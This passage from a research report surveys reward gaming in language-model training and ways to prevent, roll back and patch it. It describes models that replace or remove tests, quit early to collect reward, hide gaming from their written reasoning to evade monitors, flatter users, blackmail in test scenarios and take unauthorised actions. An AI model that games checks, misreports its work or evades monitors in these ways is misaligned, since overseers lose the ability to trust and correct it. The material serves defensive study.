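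Better design helped in two other environments. In the medical task, the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, which earned 0.5, even though agreeing with a physician earned 1. The researchers made the monitors flag more rollouts, replaced hard tasks with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or omission with a probe. Compared with training without a monitor, the version with the judge reduced gaming by about 23 percentage points without hurting performance. The version with the probe reduced it by about 22 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the other task, writing short biographies, the model gained reward by inventing facts. The improved judge cut this gaming by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9.

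Wong and colleagues reported in their conference abstract that the improvements cut gaming from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they report that some of the improvements cut it to its level before training, and that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance. This evidence all comes from one small model that answered without written reasoning, so the effects in larger models may differ.

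### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A changed reward can also reduce the visible signs of gaming while the gaming continues. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage giving the results from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

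During training, words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate gaming became 26% more common. The share of gaming that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of gamed solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted the suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty had cut gaming by more than half.

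In a comparable Google run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model discussed gaming about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the idea that the penalty made the model stop discussing gaming in the other run, though the evidence is one small comparison. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

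Once mentions of gaming affected the reward, they became a less reliable sign that gaming was happening, as Campbell's law predicts. To judge a changed reward, the developer needs a measure that is not part of the reward, such as whether each solution passes hidden tests.

The same mistake is possible when a penalty applies only to actions. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. Their monitor caught only one exploit, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. After training with a penalty, the model never used that exploit, so the monitor would have reported no gaming. But on about 26% of puzzles, the model removed the check that each number appears only once.

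### Permitting gaming during training

Jose and Stastny got different results from the UK team with inoculation prompting. In this method, the training prompt tells the model that gaming is acceptable, or even asks for it, and the developer later removes this instruction. The developer hopes that the model will learn to game when a prompt allows or requests it, without becoming more likely to game in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for the behaviour outside the prompts that the model normally receives.

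The method needs no monitor during training, so the model has none to evade, but the results are uneven. In *Steering RL Training*, all but one of the inoculated runs gamed during training, as the researchers intended. After they removed the instruction, some models rarely gamed and others almost always did. The most protective prompt told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also caused the largest loss of coding ability. A developer who can describe the loophole that precisely may be able to close it instead.

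In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated gaming at test time, but honest success fell early in training and recovered only partly. Prompts that forbade editing the test also reduced gaming quickly, but they lowered honest success more, to zero with the stricter prompt and to about 40% with the milder one.

The best result in that study came from removing the cheating examples from the training data used before reinforcement learning, then repeating both stages. Gaming stayed near zero and honest success reached about 78%, the highest of any option. This fix requires a reliable way to identify the bad examples once, instead of a monitor that remains accurate throughout reinforcement learning.

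### Confining gaming to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues developed GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) for cases where the monitor misses some kinds of gaming. They keep the original model's weights fixed and add two small sets of neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to each layer. Together, the adapters make Qwen3-8B about 0.7% larger.

The model attempts each task with both adapters active. Rollouts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward but update only the forget adapter, at double strength so that training favours them as much as it otherwise would. The average used to calculate advantages excludes flagged rollouts, which is why the early exit in the packing example gets +1.58 instead of +1.48. The retain adapter also trains by itself on separate tasks that have no exploit. After training, the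 developer deletes the forget adapter.

During training on the number puzzles with the monitor that caught only one exploit, the model used that exploit on up to 38% of puzzles. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the model gamed 1.6% of puzzles, counting all exploits, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved puzzles honestly 16 to 19 percentage points more often than before training. When they let every rollout update both adapters and then deleted one, the model still gamed about 22% of puzzles, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

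The exploits that the monitor couldn't recognise never became common, even with both adapters active, probably because the recognised exploit still earned full reward and the model had little to gain from finding another. Deleting the adapter also removed gaming that had spread to other tasks. On coding problems outside the training environment, the gaming rate fell from 40% with both adapters to 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%.

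Ward and colleagues tried a version of the method on Qwen3-32B, training it to imitate recorded rollouts instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings involved gaming, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt asked the trained model to subvert the tasks, it subverted none of the 99. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings subverted about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little gaming, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single training run.

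GRAFT can fail in two ways. If every rollout in a group games the task, the model has no honest rollouts to learn from. If what the forget adapter learns from recognised exploits doesn't carry over to unrecognised ones, the retain adapter can learn those and keep them. In six simple environments, a model with 135 million weights gamed least when trained with GRAFT, but it often learned the intended task less well than when trained with a penalty. In one of these environments, the final model gamed about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped which exploits the monitor could recognise.

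The researchers also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in practice. When only half of the number puzzles had an exploit, inoculation prompting worked about as well as GRAFT. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors and tasks that the model completed in one response, which are easier to study than a large developer's long coding tasks.

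A developer who understands an exploit should therefore usually patch it first, since a patch doesn't depend on a monitor. A penalty is reasonable to add when a simple check can detect gaming reliably, as with edits to test files. GRAFT and inoculation prompting are more useful when the developer knows that gaming is likely but can't identify all of it. Both have to be in place while the model is learning to game. If a developer adds GRAFT at step 110 of the packing run, half the rollouts already quit early because of the original weights, and deleting the forget adapter leaves those weights unchanged. At step 50, much more of the gaming could still be prevented, so it would be a better place to branch.

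## How far to go back, and what it costs

After patching the grader, a developer still has a model that learned under the old one. The developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the gaming spread, keep the current model and train the habit out of it, or restart reinforcement learning from the beginning. Suppose the developer of the parcel-packing task finds the fault at step 110, when half the rollouts quit early to collect the reward. The aim is a model that has had 110 steps of ordinary training and quits early in at most 1.3% of rollouts. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, the starting points compare like this:

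| Resume from | Early exits at that point | Steps to repeat | Steps with the patched grader until exits fall to 1.3% | Steps until both are done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 110 (repair) | 50% | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Step 95 | 10% | 15 | 160 | 160 |
| Step 50 | 2% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Step 0 (restart) | 1% | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Going back to step 50 is fastest, although early exits have already risen slightly by then, from 1% to 2%. Restarting from the beginning means repeating another 50 steps. Going back to step 95 means repeating much less, but by then the habit is common enough that removing it takes 160 steps.

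The learning rule does not account for anything else the model learns. The model would keep practising its other tasks during 190 steps of repair, so a developer who had already planned another 200 steps would lose little by repairing. A rollback removes the gaming but also discards whatever else the model learned over 60 steps.

A restart makes sense mainly when the gaming began so early that no useful checkpoint predates it. The developer then loses everything the model gained from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well after pretraining but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a scale that combines many benchmarks. If the habit came from examples used before reinforcement learning, restarting from step 0 is not enough. The developer has to clean those examples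 and repeat both stages of training, as in *Countdown-Code*.

### Days lost and days of repair

A rough rule is to go back if the training days lost are fewer than the days of repair plus the expected cost of residual gaming, which is the gaming that survives the repair. In symbols, go back if

D < R + pL

*D* is the number of days since the last acceptable checkpoint, and *R* is the number of days that repair adds to the schedule. *p* is the chance that gaming survives the repair, and *L* is the number of days lost if it does, for instance because the developer has to postpone the release. The time needed to patch the environments doesn't appear because every option requires it.

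With invented but plausible numbers, the rule gives opposite answers for gaming found after 3 days and after 40:

| | Found after 3 days | Found after 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training days lost by going back (D) | 3 | 40 |
| Days of repair (R) | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that gaming survives the repair (p) | 20% | 50% |
| Days lost if it does (L) | 10 | 30 |
| Expected cost of repairing (R + pL) | 4 | 25 |
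| Cheaper choice | Go back | Repair |

In the first case, repair alone is quicker than going back, but the risk that some gaming survives makes going back the better choice. In the second, repair takes less time even though the habit has had longer to take hold. Going back would be better there only if surviving gaming delayed the work by more than 60 days.

A rollback loses only the training done since the last acceptable checkpoint. If gaming began on day 37 of a run and the developer finds it on day 40, the developer has to repeat only three days of training. Frequent testing therefore keeps the loss small, even late in a long run.

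The chance that gaming survives is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic's work on a different fault suggests that developers should not set it too low. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, framing them and committing sabotage in test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

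A low score on the blackmail test did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A repair for reward gaming could fail in the same way if the model stops using the known exploit in the developer's tests but keeps the broader habit of gaming.

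A rollback is also risky because the model may learn another exploit during the repeated days of training. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one string that fooled their grader, two of four repeat runs switched to a new one. A fuller rule would add the expected loss from new exploits to *D*. Days also don't measure every loss. If a model that still games its tasks damages someone else's computer systems, the developer bears only part of the harm, so a rule based on the developer's own schedule will favour repair too often.

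### Three days of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing two signs of gaming.

The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts did mention a reviewer, but the model also wrote the notes on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments to stop the model from learning it again.

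The decision fits the rule. Patching only the tasks with a reviewer would have left the habit in the other tasks it had already spread to, where the graders might have done little to discourage it. Repair would have been worthwhile only if it had taken less than three days in total, after allowing for the risk that some of the habit survived. Both signs were also visible in ordinary text, which may be why the company noticed them so soon.

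The account leaves out most of what another developer would need in order to learn from it. Anthropic doesn't describe the changes to the environments or give the rate of either behaviour before or after the rollback. It also doesn't explain how it chose the checkpoint, how long the whole run was or what the three days cost. Most importantly, it mentions no control run. If the notes to the reviewer didn't return after the rollback, the changed environments may have been responsible, or the second attempt may, by chance, not have produced the same habit. A control run from the same checkpoint with the old environments would have helped to separate these explanations.

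By contrast, Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, tended to game rewards. The company doesn't say how many days were involved or what it did about the model, but after a late discovery, a rollback discards more training if the gaming started early. Anthropic has been building tools to monitor training since then, starting with a few classifiers and moving on to an automated review of every environment before and during a run. In February those tools, or the people using them, caught the problem within days. Two months later Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month, a much longer interruption than the rollback.

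Anthropic has also deliberately trained a comparison model on faulty environments to study what such training does to a model's behaviour.

### Restored weights and changed rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known rollback happened after release. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the model could earn this reward without being more helpful. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

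OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI still had the weights for that version, which it had been serving a few days earlier, so it did not have to train anything to remove the behaviour.

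The restored model also lacked the rest of the update, which included work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI could not remove only the sycophancy, because the same weights contained those improvements. To get them back without the sycophancy, it would have to train again with different rewards. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to its core training techniques in addition to the rollback.

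OpenAI responded differently to mentions of goblins in its later models. In March 2026 it retired the "Nerdy" personality, whose reward had favoured metaphors about such creatures. For later training, it removed that reward and filtered out examples containing words for them. OpenAI describes no return to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

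The rule supports this choice. The expected harm from unwanted mentions of goblins is small, so restarting a large run to remove the habit would be hard to justify. The delay could have been shorter, though. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. By then ChatGPT was mentioning goblins almost three times as often as before, but the company did not find the level alarming. With a more dangerous habit, a delay of the same few months could make an inexpensive rollback expensive.

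### The price of a rerun

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. Developers measure it in GPU-hours, each an hour's use of one of the processors that train AI models. Wong and colleagues paid about $60 for 17.5 GPU-hours, or roughly $3.40 per GPU-hour. A run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours, which would cost about $41 at that rate. Five patched runs and five control runs would cost about $410, so at this scale a developer has little financial reason to rely on a single pair of runs.

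A company can still afford larger experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, using runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours to test individual design choices and 16,000 for longer comparisons. At Wong and colleagues' rate, ten of the longer runs would cost about $540,000, and ten runs of 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $3.4 million. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research computing at about $9 billion.

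Frontier runs are much larger, and their developers rarely publish GPU-hours. Epoch AI converts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run into a price with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because much of reinforcement learning is spent generating rollouts, which uses the chips less efficiently. The same number of operations therefore costs more in reinforcement learning.

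In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

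If we assume that reinforcement learning uses a tenth of that limit, or 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives 14 to 56 million GPU-hours.

Whole frontier models can cost much more. From public statements by the company xAI, which it warns are often vague, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 caused emissions equivalent to 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide. At the 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour that it assumed, that means about 314 million kilowatt-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the training took about 220 million GPU-hours. At $3.40 an hour, the various scales compare like this:

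| Training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of Wong and colleagues' runs | 12 | $41 |
| Ten such runs | 120 | $410 |
| Test of one design choice, 8-billion-weight model | 4,000 | $14,000 |
| Longer comparison run, same model | 16,000 | $54,000 |
| A run of 100,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 | $340,000 |
| Reinforcement learning with 10²⁵ operations | 14 to 56 million | $48 to $190 million |
| All training of Grok 4 | About 220 million | About $760 million |

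A large developer may pay less than $3.40, and newer chips do more work in an hour. The last two rows are therefore accurate only to within a factor of a few, but that is enough to show why nobody repeats a frontier run ten times.

A rollback repeats only part of a run. If reinforcement learning with 10²⁵ operations lasted 60 days, repeating three of them would cost between $2.4 million and $9.5 million. A control branch of the same length would double that, though the two branches can run at the same time if the developer has spare chips. The total is a lot of money for one comparison, but it is only a tenth of the cost of the original run.

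### Delay and staff

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is almost $110 million a day. A rollback wastes only the share spent on the affected run, since the rest pays for serving customers and other research. If that share were 5%, rolling back three days would cost about $16 million. This is somewhat more than the estimate from operations, but the two methods share no data and both depend on guesses about the run's size.

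The lost time may matter more than the cost of computing. A developer can't always make up three lost days by adding chips, because each update depends on rollouts from the model that the previous update produced. Diagnosing the problem also takes time, and until the rerun starts, the chips either sit idle or keep training a model that the developer may discard.

Training pauses in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much delay companies will accept. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to block such behaviour. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both companies as trying to appear careful without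 slowing down so much that customers leave for a rival's better model. Faisal reports that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself. A three-day rollback is much shorter than any of these delays.

But companies usually have no public crisis to justify a delay. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI limited GPT-5's training partly because of strong market pressure. A team that finds gaming a week before a planned release faces the same pressure, and will be tempted to assume that the expected harm from any remaining gaming is close to zero.

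Staff time is the least documented cost. Someone has to read the rollouts, find the responsible environments, fix them and check the fixes. At Anthropic, a person has to judge every environment that the automated review flags. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that some environments were still waiting for manual review when most training had resumed. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, which shows how many people it can redirect, though they were protecting its systems, not repairing its rewards. Much of the work on environments has to be done whether the developer goes back or repairs the current model, so it affects the total cost more than the choice between them.

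### Cheaper substitutes

Since full repeats of frontier runs cost so much, developers look for smaller experiments that answer the same question. The simplest is a short branch. In the packing run, a 20-step branch costs a third as much as the 60 steps from step 50 to step 110, but its value depends heavily on where it starts:

| Branch of 20 steps from | Early exits with the old grader | Early exits with the patched grader |
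|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Step 95 | 80% | 6% |

Branching from step 50, the developer would need about 1,700 test rollouts per branch to detect the difference reliably, even before allowing for chance variation between runs. From step 95, a few dozen would be enough. Short branches are therefore most informative when they start just before the exploit takes over. The best checkpoint for testing a patch can be later than the best one for resuming the main run.

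Another option is to test one suspect environment. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as part of Anthropic's standard process, which is to form a hypothesis about the cause, train with and without the environment, develop a fix that also works on a separate test, then apply it to a large run and watch for side effects. The experiment can be much smaller than a run on the full mix of tasks. But removing an environment also removes any legitimate skills it taught, so the comparison may identify the cause without showing what a patched version would do. It can also miss a habit that several environments teach together, since the remaining ones may still reinforce it.

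A developer can also run the experiment on a smaller model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* investigates why the company's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test scenarios. Anthropic considered whether rewards in post-training, the stages after pretraining, had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, or whether the tendency came from pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it. It ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a Haiku-sized model, the smallest in its range. The misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early.

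If the rewards in this pipeline had been causing the behaviour, we would expect it to rise. The result therefore supports the second hypothesis, which Anthropic now considers the main explanation. But the small pipeline concentrated on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about whether the coding and other capability tasks in the full mix contributed. A developer investigating reward gaming needs to be especially careful about which tasks it leaves out to save money, because those may be the ones with the faulty graders.

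In a follow-up, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a Haiku-sized model on different data, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This modestly supports going back to a cleaner checkpoint, since it suggests that good initial alignment can survive later training. However, the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so they did not particularly push the models to lose what they had learned. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game environments that reward gaming.

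They also saved money in most of their experiments by using supervised training on written examples instead of reinforcement learning. This let them try many versions of the data quickly, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Supervised training works for testing a repair, but it can't show whether a patched environment still has an exploit, because a model that copies examples never searches for one.

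How well small runs predict large ones is less certain. Anthropic has applied the methods from these experiments to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but those models also changed in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

Performance can be fairly predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and uses it to predict the rest, up to 16,000. It also found that some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, so the problem would not have appeared in a shorter test. Its curves describe honest performance on mathematics, whereas gaming can appear suddenly. In the packing run, average reward stays between 0.31 and 0.32 for the first 60 steps. A curve fitted to those steps would predict about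 the same reward at step 120, but the actual figure is 0.93.

Results from a small model may also be a poor guide to a larger one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training improvements that help little or even do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. The post is about efficiency and its numbers are invented, but a fix for gaming could depend on scale in the same way. Prime Intellect's prompt sentence permitting any scoring pattern may be an example, since it seemed to prevent gaming only in the larger of two models. Chance could explain the difference, but if it is real, a developer relying on the smaller model would have chosen the wrong prompt for the larger one.

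Model size also affects which exploits a model can find. If a small model still games the patched environment, a more capable model probably can too. But a small model may never work out how to tamper with a complicated grader, so its clean result doesn't show that the patch will work on a larger one. After a clean result, the developer should test the patch on a short branch of the large model before committing weeks of training to it.

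### Data from the discarded model

Restoring a checkpoint does not remove outputs from the affected model that the developer saved elsewhere. Companies often use a model's outputs to train its successors, as examples to copy or as answers for people and other models to rank. A model may also write new training tasks or grade answers.

The habit of mentioning goblins spread partly in this way, because OpenAI did further training on model-written rollouts that mentioned them. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI could filter these examples by word, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. If it had restored an older checkpoint and trained on the same examples, the model could have learned the habit again.

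Reward gaming is harder to filter because the gamed examples usually look like successes. Suppose the packing developer saves every rollout from step 110 that earned full reward, to use as examples for the next model. At that point 50% of rollouts quit early and 15% solve the task, so 77% of the saved examples are early exits. Rolling back to step 50 and then training on these examples would teach the model the early quitting that the rollback was meant to remove. Even a small share of gamed examples can matter, as it did in *Countdown-Code*.

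If the developer understands the exploit, it can rescore the saved rollouts with the patched grader, which in this case would reject all the early exits and keep the real solutions. Rescoring misses exploits the patch doesn't cover and subtler outputs, such as notes to an imaginary reviewer in otherwise correct code. It is safer to record which checkpoint produced each example, task and score. The developer can then set aside everything from the affected period, including users' ratings of the model's answers, and return to training only what it has checked.

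## Whether patching keeps up with new exploits

If the patched environments contain another exploit, a rerun may only teach the model a different way to game the reward. Developers therefore try to find exploits before the model does. They look for a way to earn reward without doing the task, patch it, check that legitimate solutions still pass, and repeat until they find no more exploits. Then they retrain.

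In the parcel-packing task, the first search finds the early exit, and the developer patches the grader to require passes on all twenty tests. The second search might find that the program can read the twenty parcel lists and store an answer to each. The developer then has the grader generate new lists for every attempt. That patch needs checking too, because a correct program would fail if some of the new lists had no solution. The second exploit may be found only after the first patch, since a searcher that can earn full reward by quitting gains nothing by trying anything harder.

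### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this cycle with three AI agents: a hacker that looks for exploits, a fixer that patches the grader and a solver that does the task honestly. Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it never solves. Each round has three steps:

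1. The hacker tries up to three times to earn the reward without doing the task, and can see its own failed attempts. If all three fail, the loop stops and counts the task as robust.
2. The fixer studies the successful rollout and the grader's code, then changes the grader to reject the exploit. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the grader alone.
3. The solver attempts the task once under the patched grader. If it succeeds, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop undoes the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

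The loop runs for at most ten such rounds, even if the hacker is still succeeding. To widen the search, the loop also lets the hacker read the grader's code, which a model in training normally can't do, and lets fixers working on tasks with a shared grader reuse each other's patches.

The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, then had stronger models attack the patched grader. On KernelBench, a set of tasks on speeding up graphics processor programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% on the original grader to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro followed publicly reported exploits, its success rate fell from 62% to 0%. Sharing patches helped because all KernelBench tasks use the same grader. Every defence in the final grader of the task the researchers tested came from a fixer working on another task.

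The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Over 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% when it devised its own attacks, but only from 50% to 39% when it followed methods that human researchers had proposed. Patching the grader cannot fix some of these tasks. One requires the agent to securely erase a file, but from inside the test system a securely erased file looks the same as an ordinary deleted one.

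Patches also blocked honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, to save compute, the researchers had replaced the solver with one stored solution, which happened not to use the standard method shown in the task instructions. The fixer blocked that method without detecting the problem, and the final grader rejected every honest attempt by the two stronger models. A further repair after the loop brought the pass rates back to 98% and 92%, while the attack success rate stayed at 0%. But when the researchers applied the same repair to the grader from round 5, Gemini's attack success rate rose from 0% to 61%, because that grader had been blocking exploits mainly by rejecting almost everything.

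Three failed attacks are weak evidence that a task is robust. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, three independent attacks all fail 73% of the time. It takes about 300 straight failures to be 95% sure that the chance is below 1%. Even an exploit much rarer than that can spread in training, as the test-overwriting one did after starting at 0.09%. In a version of the loop without code access or shared patches, the hacker gave up in round 2. Claude Opus 4.7 then broke the supposedly robust grader in 61% of attacks, as often as it had broken the original. In the full version, by contrast, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, including rounds for sharing patches, although the stronger models had not succeeded against any grader since round 8.

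### Preparing for a stronger model

In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (an overlapping team) developed the method further in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They asked whether a weaker model could protect environments against a stronger one if it had more compute. Developers face this problem before every large training run, because the model the run will produce doesn't exist yet.

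The algorithm first moves the grader into a separate system that the model can't reach. Only files on an approved list cross from the model's workspace to the grader. The hacker then looks for an exploit and can read both the grader's code and the list. Another model checks that the hacker really cheated. The fixer may change the grader, the workspace or the list.

Each patch must pass three checks. A reviewer rejects any patch that weakens a real requirement of the task. The patched grader must accept stored honest solutions, and a solver that hasn't seen the code must solve the task from scratch. A rejected patch goes back to the fixer with the reason. The loop stops when the hacker finds no exploit within its attack budget, or after a fixed number of rounds.

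The researchers used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and tested the results with stronger models. With Claude Opus 5, the rates per attempt were:

| State of the environments | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when Opus 5 can read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After moving the grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
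| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader accounts for more than two thirds of the fall in ordinary attacks. The rate of these attacks hardly changed between rounds 5 and 15, while attacks by a model that could read the code kept getting harder. The last column shows that many faults remain. A model in training usually can't read the grader either. But it makes far more attempts than these attackers and gets a score for each, so it may gradually learn what the grader accepts.

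Searching again after each patch worked better than patching once. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and having the fixer respond to all of them in a single patch. With the same kind of checks, this left ordinary attacks succeeding 24.5% of the time, twice the rate after repeated rounds. When the researchers removed all three checks, successful attacks became slightly rarer, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

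Hardening worked less well on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks that more closely resembles the training environments developers mass-produce. Opus 5 succeeded in 90.1% of ordinary attacks before hardening and 35.1% afterwards.

Both studies used attackers that were told to cheat, so they measured whether cheating was possible and did not test how often an ordinary model would do it. Neither study trained a model on the hardened environments, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

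### Where patching has worked

Ordinary models game less in hardened environments. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. The prompts didn't mention cheating, and every task had an honest solution. The models used an exploit in 6.5% of runs in the original environments, which Thaman modelled on common practice, and in 0.8% of runs in hardened versions. Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

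Thaman made four simple changes: restricting which files the model could read, protecting the grader and making it reject malformed answers, checking each step, and randomising intermediate results. Protecting the grader alone cut exploits by 41.5%, restricting files alone cut them by 36.9%, and all four changes together cut them by 87.7%. In one original task, OpenAI's o3 found a file left over from grading and copied the answers from it. Once the file was gone, o3 solved the task honestly.

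The study used the same models in both conditions, so it did not measure what they would have learned from training in either one. It also counted exploits with fixed rules. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found no missed cases, but a cleverer exploit might not match any of the rules. On more difficult versions of the tasks with the same exploits available, every model gamed at least as often as before, and usually more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless graders improve along with the models.

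Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports evidence from a large training run. Xiaomi first cleaned its coding environments of leftovers that could reveal a solution, such as build logs, cached files and later versions of the project. It then had an AI agent look for exploits, starting from ones that earlier models had used. The agent found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training. Xiaomi repeatedly improved the cleaning and reran the agent, which kept finding more exploits, until it found none that worked in any environment.

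*MiMo-V2.6* also audited rollouts throughout the training that followed, and gave zero reward to those it confirmed as gaming. Confirmed gaming stayed below 2% of rollouts for both of the models it trained. That is low, but each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1% would be 250 gamed rollouts per step. The share also leaves out any gaming the audits missed. The paper describes no control run with uncleaned environments, so we can't tell how much gaming the search prevented.

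### Where it has fallen behind

The company General Reasoning had a harder time with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model it trained to work in teams of up to nine agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team checked the environments before training and then audited rollouts every one to three days. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code.

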